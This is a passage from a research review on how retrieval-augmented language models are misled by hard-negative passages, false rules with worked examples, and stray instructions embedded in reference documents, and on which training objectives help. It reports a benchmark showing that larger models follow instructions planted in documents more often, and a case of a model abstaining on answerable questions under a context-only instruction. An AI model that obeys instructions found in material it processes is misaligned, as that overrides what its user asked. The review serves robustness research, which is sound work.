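Pandey's losses are so large that the set-up probably explains part of them. Even with a golden passage, the 7-billion-parameter model lost 41.6% of its known answers and answered only 14.6% of the questions it hadn't known. That implies an overall accuracy of about 23%, while the older Qwen-7B scored 47% with a golden passage in Fang and colleagues' test. Their questions were easier, since at least two retrieved passages had to contain the answer, whereas half of Pandey's required several steps. Pandey also compressed the models to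 four bits per parameter and scored them by exact match, so a longer but correct reply to a known question counted as a loss.

The default prompt also included an instruction to answer from the provided context. Such an instruction can stop a model from giving answers it could give from memory. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) told a model to answer only from the context and gave it three true but off-topic passages. The model abstained in all 147 runs, although it could answer many of the questions without passages. For instance, it could answer from memory that Colin Kaepernick had played for the San Francisco 49ers, but it replied that it had too little information when retrieval missed the answer. It did so because it was following the instruction, not because the passages had misled it.

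Cao and colleagues gave the opposite instruction. If the passages lacked the answer, the model had to answer by itself and could not refuse. This may be one reason their models seem so robust. But permission to use memory doesn't always help a small model. In a pilot with only 200 questions, Pandey told the 3-billion-parameter model to use the context only if it helped. The model scored 12.5%, compared with 12.0% under the default prompt and 19.5% without retrieval.

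### False rules with worked examples

Retrieved text can also mislead by setting a pattern. *When Context Misleads* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with FakeContext-Bench, a set of 3,500 items in seven subjects, including physics, statistics and history. Each prompt states a false rule, gives several worked examples that follow it, and ends with a new question. A model's score is the share of real answers among its responses that give either the real answer or the one the false rule implies.

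In Qwen3 base models, this share fell from 27.6% at 0.6 billion parameters to 24.1% at 14 billion. Over the same range, accuracy on a separate test of learning valid rules from examples rose from 44.9% to 72.3%. The decline in resistance is small, but models that know more might be expected to improve. Removing the worked examples raised the share by 29.8 points on average, while removing only the statement of the false rule raised it by 7.5. The examples therefore caused most of the harm, and larger models are better at continuing the pattern in those examples.

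Of the six recent models that Li and colleagues tried on this test, GPT-5.6 Sol did best at 55.1% and Gemini 3.5 Flash did worst at 13.6%. These scores don't necessarily mean that the models believed the rules. The prompts only hint that a rule is false, for instance by presenting it as someone's personal theory, so a model could reasonably conclude that the user wanted to see the theory applied.

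### Instructions left in the reference text

Documents often contain instructions written for another purpose. A draft may include an editor's note to shorten a paragraph, and text copied from a website may include "Output as JSON". *The Curse of Helpfulness* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces DistractionIF, a benchmark that tests whether models follow such instructions.

Each item pairs a reference text with a main instruction, such as to translate the text or extract names and dates from it. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the texts and put three stray instructions in each, choosing from more than 40 types covering, for example, format, length, language or tone. These instructions look like ordinary notes and side remarks, not attacks. Su and colleagues presented the same kind of material in three layouts, with the main instruction in the same message as the text, in a later message, or in the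 system prompt, where developers put standing instructions.

GPT-4o judged whether each answer carried out the main task, ignored each of the three stray instructions and kept the right format. An answer passed only if it met all five conditions. Su and colleagues checked 200 of GPT-4o's judgments for each of several representative models and found few disagreements.

When the models did not write out their reasoning, the average pass rate was 66.0% for Qwen3-0.6B and 37.6% for Qwen3-235B. It was lower for the larger model in all three layouts, by up to 30 points. The scoring magnifies the difference because a single slip fails the whole answer. If stray instructions were the only cause of failure and acted independently, the chance of resisting each one would be about 87% for the smaller model and 72% for the larger.

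Su and colleagues attribute the decline to over-interpretation. Small models tend to process the reference text as one block, including any notes, while larger models tend to pick out a main body and treat the notes around it as requests. Small models may also succeed partly because they can't carry out a stray instruction, even if they don't recognise it as stray.

The decline with size comes from one model family. Leading commercial models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, generally did better than the others, though none was fully robust. Letting Qwen3 models reason before answering lowered the scores of dense models of up to 32 billion parameters, which use all their parameters for every token, but raised the scores of three mixture-of-experts models, which use only some. Su and colleagues caution that they can't fully separate the effect of this design from that of size. But total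 size alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because the smallest mixture-of-experts model has 30 billion parameters, slightly fewer than the largest dense model.

To look for a cause, they took 131 answers in which Qwen3-235B had failed badly and measured their perplexity, or how improbable the text was, under smaller Qwen3 models. The bad answers had 2.24 times the perplexity of correct answers to the same prompts under the 0.6-billion-parameter model, but only 1.30 times under the 32-billion-parameter one. However, Qwen3-235B had written the bad answers and Gemini 3 Pro the correct ones, so the ratio may have been lower for the larger Qwen3 models partly because the wording of the bad answers resembled their own.

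Su and colleagues fixed much of the problem by training Qwen3-8B on 2,000 new items in the one-message layout. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that generates several answers to each prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The reward was the share of the five conditions that an answer met.

| Layout | Before training | After training |
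| --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction and text in one message | 54.0 | 66.0 |
| Text first, instruction later | 63.4 | 66.3 |
| Instruction in the system prompt | 60.0 | 75.5 |

The average pass rate rose from 59.1% to 69.3%, above the 66.0% of the untrained 0.6-billion-parameter model. Scores on two general tests of instruction following rose slightly, so the model hadn't simply become less willing to follow instructions. The training and test items came from the same procedure, however, so the gain might be smaller on real documents. The perplexity ratio rose only from 1.45 to 1.51, still far below the 2.24 of the smallest model, which had a lower average pass rate. A shrinking ratio therefore can't fully explain the larger models' failures.

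A model can use its own knowledge to reject a false claim, such as that Munich is the capital of Germany, and larger models usually know more. That knowledge doesn't help with a stray instruction such as "Output as JSON", which is neither true nor false. The model has to work out whether the instruction comes from the user or just appears in the user's material. Larger models are better at spotting and carrying out instructions, which can make them more likely to follow a stray one.

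### What this implies for robust losses

The case for dropping robust losses in large models is strongest for irrelevant passages, which lower the largest untrained Llama-2 model's score by only 1.4 points. RetRobust's mixed training data had helped most against these same passages. Hard negatives do less harm as models grow, but they still lower the same model's score by 5.2 points, so training has more left to correct.

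The evidence suggests that models resist counterfactual passages better as they grow, but that the improvement mostly levels off early. Llama-2 did not improve beyond 13 billion parameters and Cerebras-GPT improved little beyond 2.7 billion, although Pythia kept improving. Nobody has run Fang and colleagues' test across the sizes of a current model family, so the plateau may be limited to older models. Until someone does, developers can't assume that a larger model will resist false passages without being trained to.

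Larger models resist false rules with worked examples no better than smaller ones, and stray instructions did more harm as size increased in the one model family where Su and colleagues traced the trend. These results don't show that V-REx or RAAT is needed, because their training data contained neither kind of text. GRPO's success shows that a model can learn to ignore stray instructions without becoming smaller or less capable.

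None of these trends explains why V-REx lost its lead between Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, which are nearly the same size. If V-REx helped Llama-3 less because Llama-3 was harder to mislead, that must be due to how Meta trained it. This is plausible, given how much instruction tuning changed the effect of a single false sentence on models of a fixed size.

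## Which training objectives help recent models ignore misleading text?

Hard negatives still harm recent reasoning models enough to leave a better training objective plenty of room to help. In *Lost in the Noise*, the most direct comparison of objectives on such models, Lee, Jo and colleagues trained three models on the same noisy data in several ways. On tests with hard negatives, reinforcement learning raised all three models' average scores, while standard fine-tuning lowered two of them. Other researchers have kept the ordinary loss and changed the passages, the target text or the attention mechanism, usually gaining a few points.

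### What hard negatives cost recent models

Lee and colleagues built NoisyBench, a benchmark of 2,766 examples from eleven datasets. Three datasets test question answering from retrieved text (SealQA, MultihopRAG and Musique), and three test reasoning, including AIME25, which contains competition mathematics problems. Three more contain multiple-choice questions about self-awareness, survival instinct and social bias, and the last two test tool use in simulated customer service.

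Each model attempts every example without added text and then with random documents, unrelated chat histories or hard negatives. For the retrieval datasets, the hard negatives come from the original benchmarks. For the reasoning and multiple-choice datasets, Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote long passages that look relevant but don't help. The table gives each model's average over the eleven datasets.

| Model | Nothing added | Random documents | Random chats | Hard negatives |
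| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 70.6 | 65.2 | 56.9 | 45.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 58.8 | 49.9 | 49.3 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.4 | 45.2 | 46.5 | 32.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 |

These are harmonic means, which a single low score can pull down sharply. Gemini-2.5-Pro's harmonic mean fell by 38% with hard negatives, while the ordinary mean of its eleven scores fell by 29%, from 80.2 to 57.0. All seven models date from 2025, so the newest models may not show the same drops.

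On the retrieval datasets, the drop in score depended heavily on the kind of passage added. Random documents lowered Gemini-2.5-Pro's score by 0.5 to 3 points on each dataset. With hard negatives, it lost 51 points on MultihopRAG and 50 on Musique, but only 1.6 on SealQA. By contrast, gpt-oss-120b lost 4.6 points on MultihopRAG and 22.8 on SealQA. Gemini-2.5-Pro had scored higher on all three datasets when nothing was added, so a higher score without added passages doesn't guarantee better resistance to them.

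The exact size of these drops is uncertain because Lee and colleagues report two very different scores under the same model name. With hard negatives, untrained Qwen3-30B scored 28.0 on MultihopRAG in this comparison but 61.0 in their later training experiment.

Among Qwen3 models, increasing the size from 4 to 8 billion parameters brought the largest improvement, and increasing it from 14 to 32 billion brought almost none.

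Longer reasoning didn't help either. Lee and colleagues generated five answers to each question and sorted them by length. With hard negatives, the longer answers were less accurate on every benchmark tested. Models also wrote more when the distracting text was more similar to the question, apparently because they were checking whether it was useful.

### Different objectives on the same data

Lee and colleagues built the NoisyInstruct training set from a general collection of mathematics, coding, science and conversation tasks. Some prompts contain only the question, and others add distracting text, a hint or both. The hint gives useful, encyclopedia-style background but, unlike a golden passage, never states the answer.

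They used this data in three ways. Standard fine-tuning taught the model to reproduce the correct answer and the useful text. Reinforcement learning with an outcome reward gave credit for a correct final answer. The third method added a rationale-aware reward (RARE) for copying or paraphrasing the useful text in a marked part of the model's reasoning. A judge model compared that part with the reference to decide whether it earned the reward. Both reinforcement-learning methods used GRPO, which Su and colleagues also used to teach Qwen3-8B to ignore stray instructions.

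The table shows scores with hard negatives. "All" is the harmonic mean of the eleven datasets, and "retrieval" is the arithmetic mean of the three retrieval datasets.

| Training | Qwen3-4B, all | Qwen3-4B, retrieval | DeepSeek 8B, all | DeepSeek 8B, retrieval | Qwen3-30B, all | Qwen3-30B, retrieval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 24.6 | 26.5 | 6.3 | 18.4 | 41.6 | 48.3 |
| None, with a special prompt | 25.0 | 27.7 | 14.4 | 17.1 | 42.2 | 52.8 |
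| Standard fine-tuning | 16.7 | 18.4 | 14.7 | 16.5 | 27.5 | 30.4 |
| Outcome reward | 31.5 | 27.4 | 23.4 | 36.1 | 42.3 | 51.4 |
| Outcome reward and RARE | 33.4 | 29.7 | 25.6 | 32.7 | 44.4 | 53.2 |

The combined reward has the best overall average on every model, and it helps the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model more than the 30-billion one (8.8 points against 2.8). But on the retrieval datasets, the larger Qwen model gained more (4.9 points against 3.2), and the prompt meant to help a model search through a large body of text gave it almost the same gain without any training. On these datasets, adding RARE to the outcome reward raised the score by about two points on each Qwen model but lowered it by 3.4 on the DeepSeek model.

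Standard fine-tuning lowered two of the DeepSeek model's three retrieval scores, but its overall average rose from 6.3 to 14.7, an apparent exception to the harm from this training. Almost all of that rise comes from one customer-service dataset, where the score went from 0.8 to 3.9, because the average is a harmonic mean, which gives low scores more weight. Changing only that score in the model's results before fine-tuning would also give an average of 14.7.

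Lee and colleagues attribute the failure of standard fine-tuning to catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier abilities as it learns new data. The results with random documents support this. On the retrieval datasets, standard fine-tuning lowered Qwen3-4B's mean from 58.2 to 34.2 in that setting, a larger fall than with hard negatives. If the model had only failed to learn to ignore hard negatives, it would not have become so much worse at ignoring irrelevant text.

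The objective therefore mattered a great deal here, but partly because standard fine-tuning damaged the model. Reinforcement learning strengthens answers that the model already produces, while standard fine-tuning trains it to imitate text from elsewhere, which may explain why the fine-tuned model forgot more. RetRobust used ordinary retrieval questions as training data, and this result doesn't show that standard fine-tuning fails with such data.

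The baseline for Qwen3-4B is also unclear. Its untrained average with hard negatives is 24.6 here but 32.7 in the main benchmark, and its AIME25 score is 14.4 instead of 59.3. These gaps suggest a different version of the model or a tighter limit on reasoning length. The best trained score, 33.4, is barely higher than the main benchmark's untrained average of 32.7.

### Credit for the right source

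An outcome reward can't distinguish an answer based on the useful text from a lucky guess. Suppose the model writes three answers to a prompt, which is the number Lee and colleagues used. GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average for the group. If the two rewards are worth one point each, the differences from that average, before any rescaling, are as follows:

| Answer | Outcome reward only | Outcome reward and RARE |
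| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, with the useful text | +0.33 | +0.67 |
| Correct, with distracting text | +0.33 | −0.33 |
| Wrong, with the useful text | −0.67 | −0.33 |

The outcome reward makes both correct answers more likely. Adding RARE favours only the correct answer that also found the right text, and it discourages the wrong answer less because part of its reasoning was sound.

Unlike RARE, V-REx compares losses between retrieval conditions. It uses only the average loss in each condition, which can show that golden passages are easier than noisy ones but not which text the model used. Under V-REx, a model can therefore gain by doing worse in an easy condition, which never happens under RARE. After training with RARE, the models also did better on NoisyBench without distracting text.

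RARE needs more detailed supervision than V-REx. V-REx needs only a label for each retrieval condition, while RARE needs a reference text for each question and a judge to recognise it. When a prompt contains no useful text, the model has nothing to find, so RARE doesn't directly teach it to abstain.

*Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) aims to repair the variance penalty itself. It applies V-REx to safety training with two contexts, an easy one where answers are simple to verify and a harder, noisier one. Its method, AIR, blocks the penalty's gradient from reaching the easy context, so the penalty can only push the model to improve on the harder one.

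The same change could protect performance on golden passages, although prompts without the answer would still attract a penalty for being harder.

### Reasoning as part of the target

A model can also learn to identify useful passages under the ordinary loss. *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) studied prompts with many retrieved passages, where hard negatives accumulate. Adding passages at first improved accuracy and then often reduced it, especially with a strong retriever. On Natural Questions, the strong retriever e5 found a relevant passage among its top 40 results for 90% of questions, compared with 73% for BM25, which matches words. However, e5's hard negatives were more misleading than BM25's.

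In one experiment, the prompt contained one golden passage and varying numbers of bad passages. Gemini-1.5-Pro coped well with random passages but lost accuracy with hard negatives. Amiraz and colleagues similarly found that re-ranking the search results made the bad passages that remained near the top more distracting. Better retrieval can therefore offset some of the resistance that models gain as they improve.

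Jin and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-Nemo-12B and Gemini-1.0-Pro on four datasets, with retrieved passages in the prompt, and tested them on nine others. The trained models did better than the corresponding chat models with retrieval, and their accuracy fell less as the number of passages grew. They also usually did better than models fine-tuned on questions and answers without passages. Neither comparison isolates the value of hard negatives, because neither baseline had trained on clean passages, so some of the gain may come from learning to use retrieved text of any kind.

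A further version of the training added a paragraph that identifies the relevant passages before giving the answer. Gemini-1.5-Pro wrote these paragraphs. If r is the paragraph and a the answer, the ordinary loss splits into two parts:

−log P(r | q, D) − log P(a | r, q, D)

The first part trains the model to judge relevance, and the second trains it to answer given that judgement. The plots show this version consistently beating training on answers alone, on a sample of 1,000 questions from each test set. Like RARE, it rewards an intermediate step, but by making the model imitate a fixed text. That text also contains a stronger model's judgement, so the gain doesn't come only from asking the model to reason.

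The choice of retriever also mattered during training. A model trained on passages from BM25 did better with Contriever than with BGE, while training on passages from e5 transferred better to BGE. Training on a mixture of BM25 and e5 passages gave the best results with all four retrievers. Different retrievers would be natural environments for an invariance loss, but Jin and colleagues pooled their passages and trained with the ordinary loss.

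They also varied how many passages each training prompt contained. Training with the maximum of 40 worked best for every number of passages in the test, although all five versions were within about five points of each other.

### Choosing the most distracting passages

Amiraz and colleagues also kept the ordinary loss but selected the passages that were hardest for a model to reject. They collected candidates from search results and from a language model that wrote misleading passages. Half of the training prompts combined a relevant passage with the four most distracting ones, while the other half contained the five most distracting passages and no relevant one. The baseline used the same 800 questions with the top five search results.

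The table shows how many points this harder training added over the baseline, averaged over four question sets.

| Test prompts | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without the answer | +11.4 | +9.1 |
| With the answer | +1.5 | −1.2 |
| All | +4.9 | +2.4 |

The overall gain was half as large in the larger model as in the smaller one. Most of the gain on prompts without the answer remained, but on prompts with the answer, the training went from helping slightly to hurting slightly. The overall benefit can therefore shrink even when the loss function stays the same and the training still protects the model against bad passages. This comparison covers only one pair of models, and a third of the test prompts came from the same selection process as the harder training data.

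The larger gain also has a drawback. When no passage contains the answer, the training target is still the correct answer, so the model learns to rely on its memory. That helps if the model knows the answer, but may encourage it to guess if it doesn't. Accuracy scores can't measure how many more false answers result.

Larger models could still benefit from resisting misleading passages. On Natural Questions, Amiraz and colleagues added one highly distracting passage to a golden passage. Without fine-tuning, Llama-3.2-3B lost 11.1 points, Llama-3.1-8B lost 6.7 and Llama-3.3-70B lost 5.9. The 70B model has nearly nine times as many parameters as the 8B model, but its loss was only 0.8 points smaller.

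### When the facts stay the same

Even a golden passage can lead a model to different answers depending on how the passage is written and formatted. *Quantifying and Improving the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces SURE, a framework that changes passages while keeping their meaning. It varies the writing style, whether a language model wrote the text, the order of sentences, the format (such as HTML), and details such as a date or web address. For style and authorship, another language model rewrites the passage, and an automatic check removes versions whose meaning has changed.

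Stability was measured as the share of cases in which the model's answer stayed correct or stayed wrong after the change. Average accuracy can hide instability. Simplifying the style of golden passages hardly changed Mistral-7B's accuracy on questions it could answer from memory, which went from 73.0% to 73.4%, but 7.3% of its answers went from right to wrong and 7.7% from wrong to right.

An invariance objective fits this setting better than it fits a comparison between golden and noisy passages, because the original and altered passages both contain the answer. Yang and colleagues instead trained Llama-3.1-8B with simpler methods. Standard fine-tuning trained the model to give the correct answer with either passage. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which ATM used to train its attacker, trained the model to prefer the correct answer over an incorrect one.

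| Training | Wikipedia passages, average stability | Web passages, average stability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 32.7 | 92.4 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 97.8 | 94.1 |
| DPO | 96.9 | 96.0 |

The huge improvement on Wikipedia passages is misleading because Yang and colleagues selected test cases on which untrained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B were unstable, so the starting score was low by design. The web passages are a better test of transfer because they came from a different search engine and question set. On those passages, standard fine-tuning added 1.7 points and DPO added 3.7, which suggests that the objective can matter a little when the training pairs stay the same. But a model can be stable by giving the same wrong answer twice, so stability alone doesn't show how much accuracy improved.

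Making models larger or having them reason more didn't reliably remove the problem. Stability generally rose with size among Qwen2.5 models up to 32 billion parameters, then fell at 72 billion for three of the five kinds of change. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, averaged 85.9%, compared with 95.2% for DeepSeek-V3, the model DeepSeek built it on. Together with Lee and colleagues' finding on long answers, these results suggest that reasoning helps mainly when training teaches a model which text to reason from.

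### Changing the attention mechanism

Liu, Lin and Liu (2026), in *Tackling the Inherent Difficulty of Noise Filtering in RAG*, argue that the difficulty of training a model to ignore irrelevant text lies in how fine-tuning changes attention. A model scores how much one token should attend to another, then converts the scores into weights that sum to 1. Fine-tuning adds an update to each score. This update must be much lower for irrelevant tokens than for relevant ones to suppress irrelevant text, and almost the same across relevant tokens to preserve the model's existing balance among them.

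They prove that if each relevant token's weight may change by at most a proportion ε, the updates for relevant tokens can differ by only about ln(1/(1 − ε)), or 0.05 for a 5% change. Reducing an irrelevant token's weight a hundredfold relative to the relevant tokens requires a difference of about 4.6 between their updates.

The proof applies only to a model that must preserve its original attention pattern. A fine-tuned model might learn a different pattern that works just as well, or use some attention heads for filtering and others for reasoning. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility but argue that fine-tuning can't change an existing model enough without damaging it. So their theory gives a reason to expect difficulty, but doesn't prove that standard fine-tuning must fail.

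Their remedy passes the update x through a curved function before adding it to the score:

g(x) = max(ξ tanh x, x) if x ≥ 0, and min(ξ tanh x, x) if x < 0

With ξ = 5, updates of −0.5 and +0.5 become −2.3 and +2.3, which sharply separates the two tokens. Updates of 2 and 3 become 4.8 and 5.0, so two clearly relevant tokens stay close. The training loss is still the ordinary one.

They compared this with LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices instead of all the model's weights. Each test prompt contained the golden passages and three distracting ones, with the question first. The scores below are averages over five datasets for Llama-3.1-8B.

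| Training | Ordinary attention | Modified attention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 52.3 | – |
| LoRA | 72.4 | 74.7 |
| All weights | 74.6 | 76.4 |

Ordinary LoRA training added 20 points, and modifying the attention added another 2.3. Training all the weights without the modification did nearly as well as LoRA with it. Standard fine-tuning was therefore effective, although the modification improved both kinds of training. The modification also added 1.6 to 2.6 points on three models when the prompt contained only the five top-ranked passages, whether or not they held the answer.

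Putting the question before the passages also helped. A language model reads from left to right, so it can't use the question to judge a passage that comes before it. For the untrained Llama model, this change raised the average from 48.1 to 52.3. After LoRA training, the gain was only 0.8 points.

### Invariance and worst-case losses since 2025

None of these experiments tests whether V-REx would still help a recent model. A limited search found no 2026 study that trains a recent model with IRM or V-REx to answer from retrieved text. For adversarial losses, the nearest evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who tested RAAT and ATM on Qwen3-8B and found that only ATM improved on the untrained model. CoRM-RAG, by Liu and colleagues, trains the system that ranks passages and leaves the answering model unchanged.

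According to *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* (2026), researchers designed IRM and related methods mainly for classification and had not adapted them to text generation with LoRA, which may explain the gap. Ding and colleagues' experiment shows that V-REx can be used for generation, but recent work on these losses has mostly turned to other problems.

Worst-case training has spread to general language-model training. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) groups problems by difficulty and concentrates training on the group where the model does worst. *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training* (2026) treats sources of training data as the groups and tries to track which source is worst as the model learns. Kinds of retrieved passage could also serve as groups. But prompts that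 don't contain the answer would often form the worst group because they are harder, so most of the training might go to prompts where little improvement is possible.

In *FinRegQA-EU*, the closest application to document-based answers, Rakhmasari, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 on questions about European financial regulation, using pairs of good and corrupted answers. Some corrupted answers cited the wrong article of a law, and others contained invented claims. The methods included standard fine-tuning, DPO and a version of DPO that focuses on the group of examples with the highest loss.

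On 100 test questions, judge models gave standard fine-tuning the highest scores, but it had the lowest citation F1. It produced three times as many citations, most of them unsupported. DPO and the worst-group version had the best citation F1 among the fine-tuned models. Because Rakhmasari and colleagues corrupted the answers and not the retrieved passages, the experiment tests whether a model learns to avoid false citations, not whether it can resist a misleading source.
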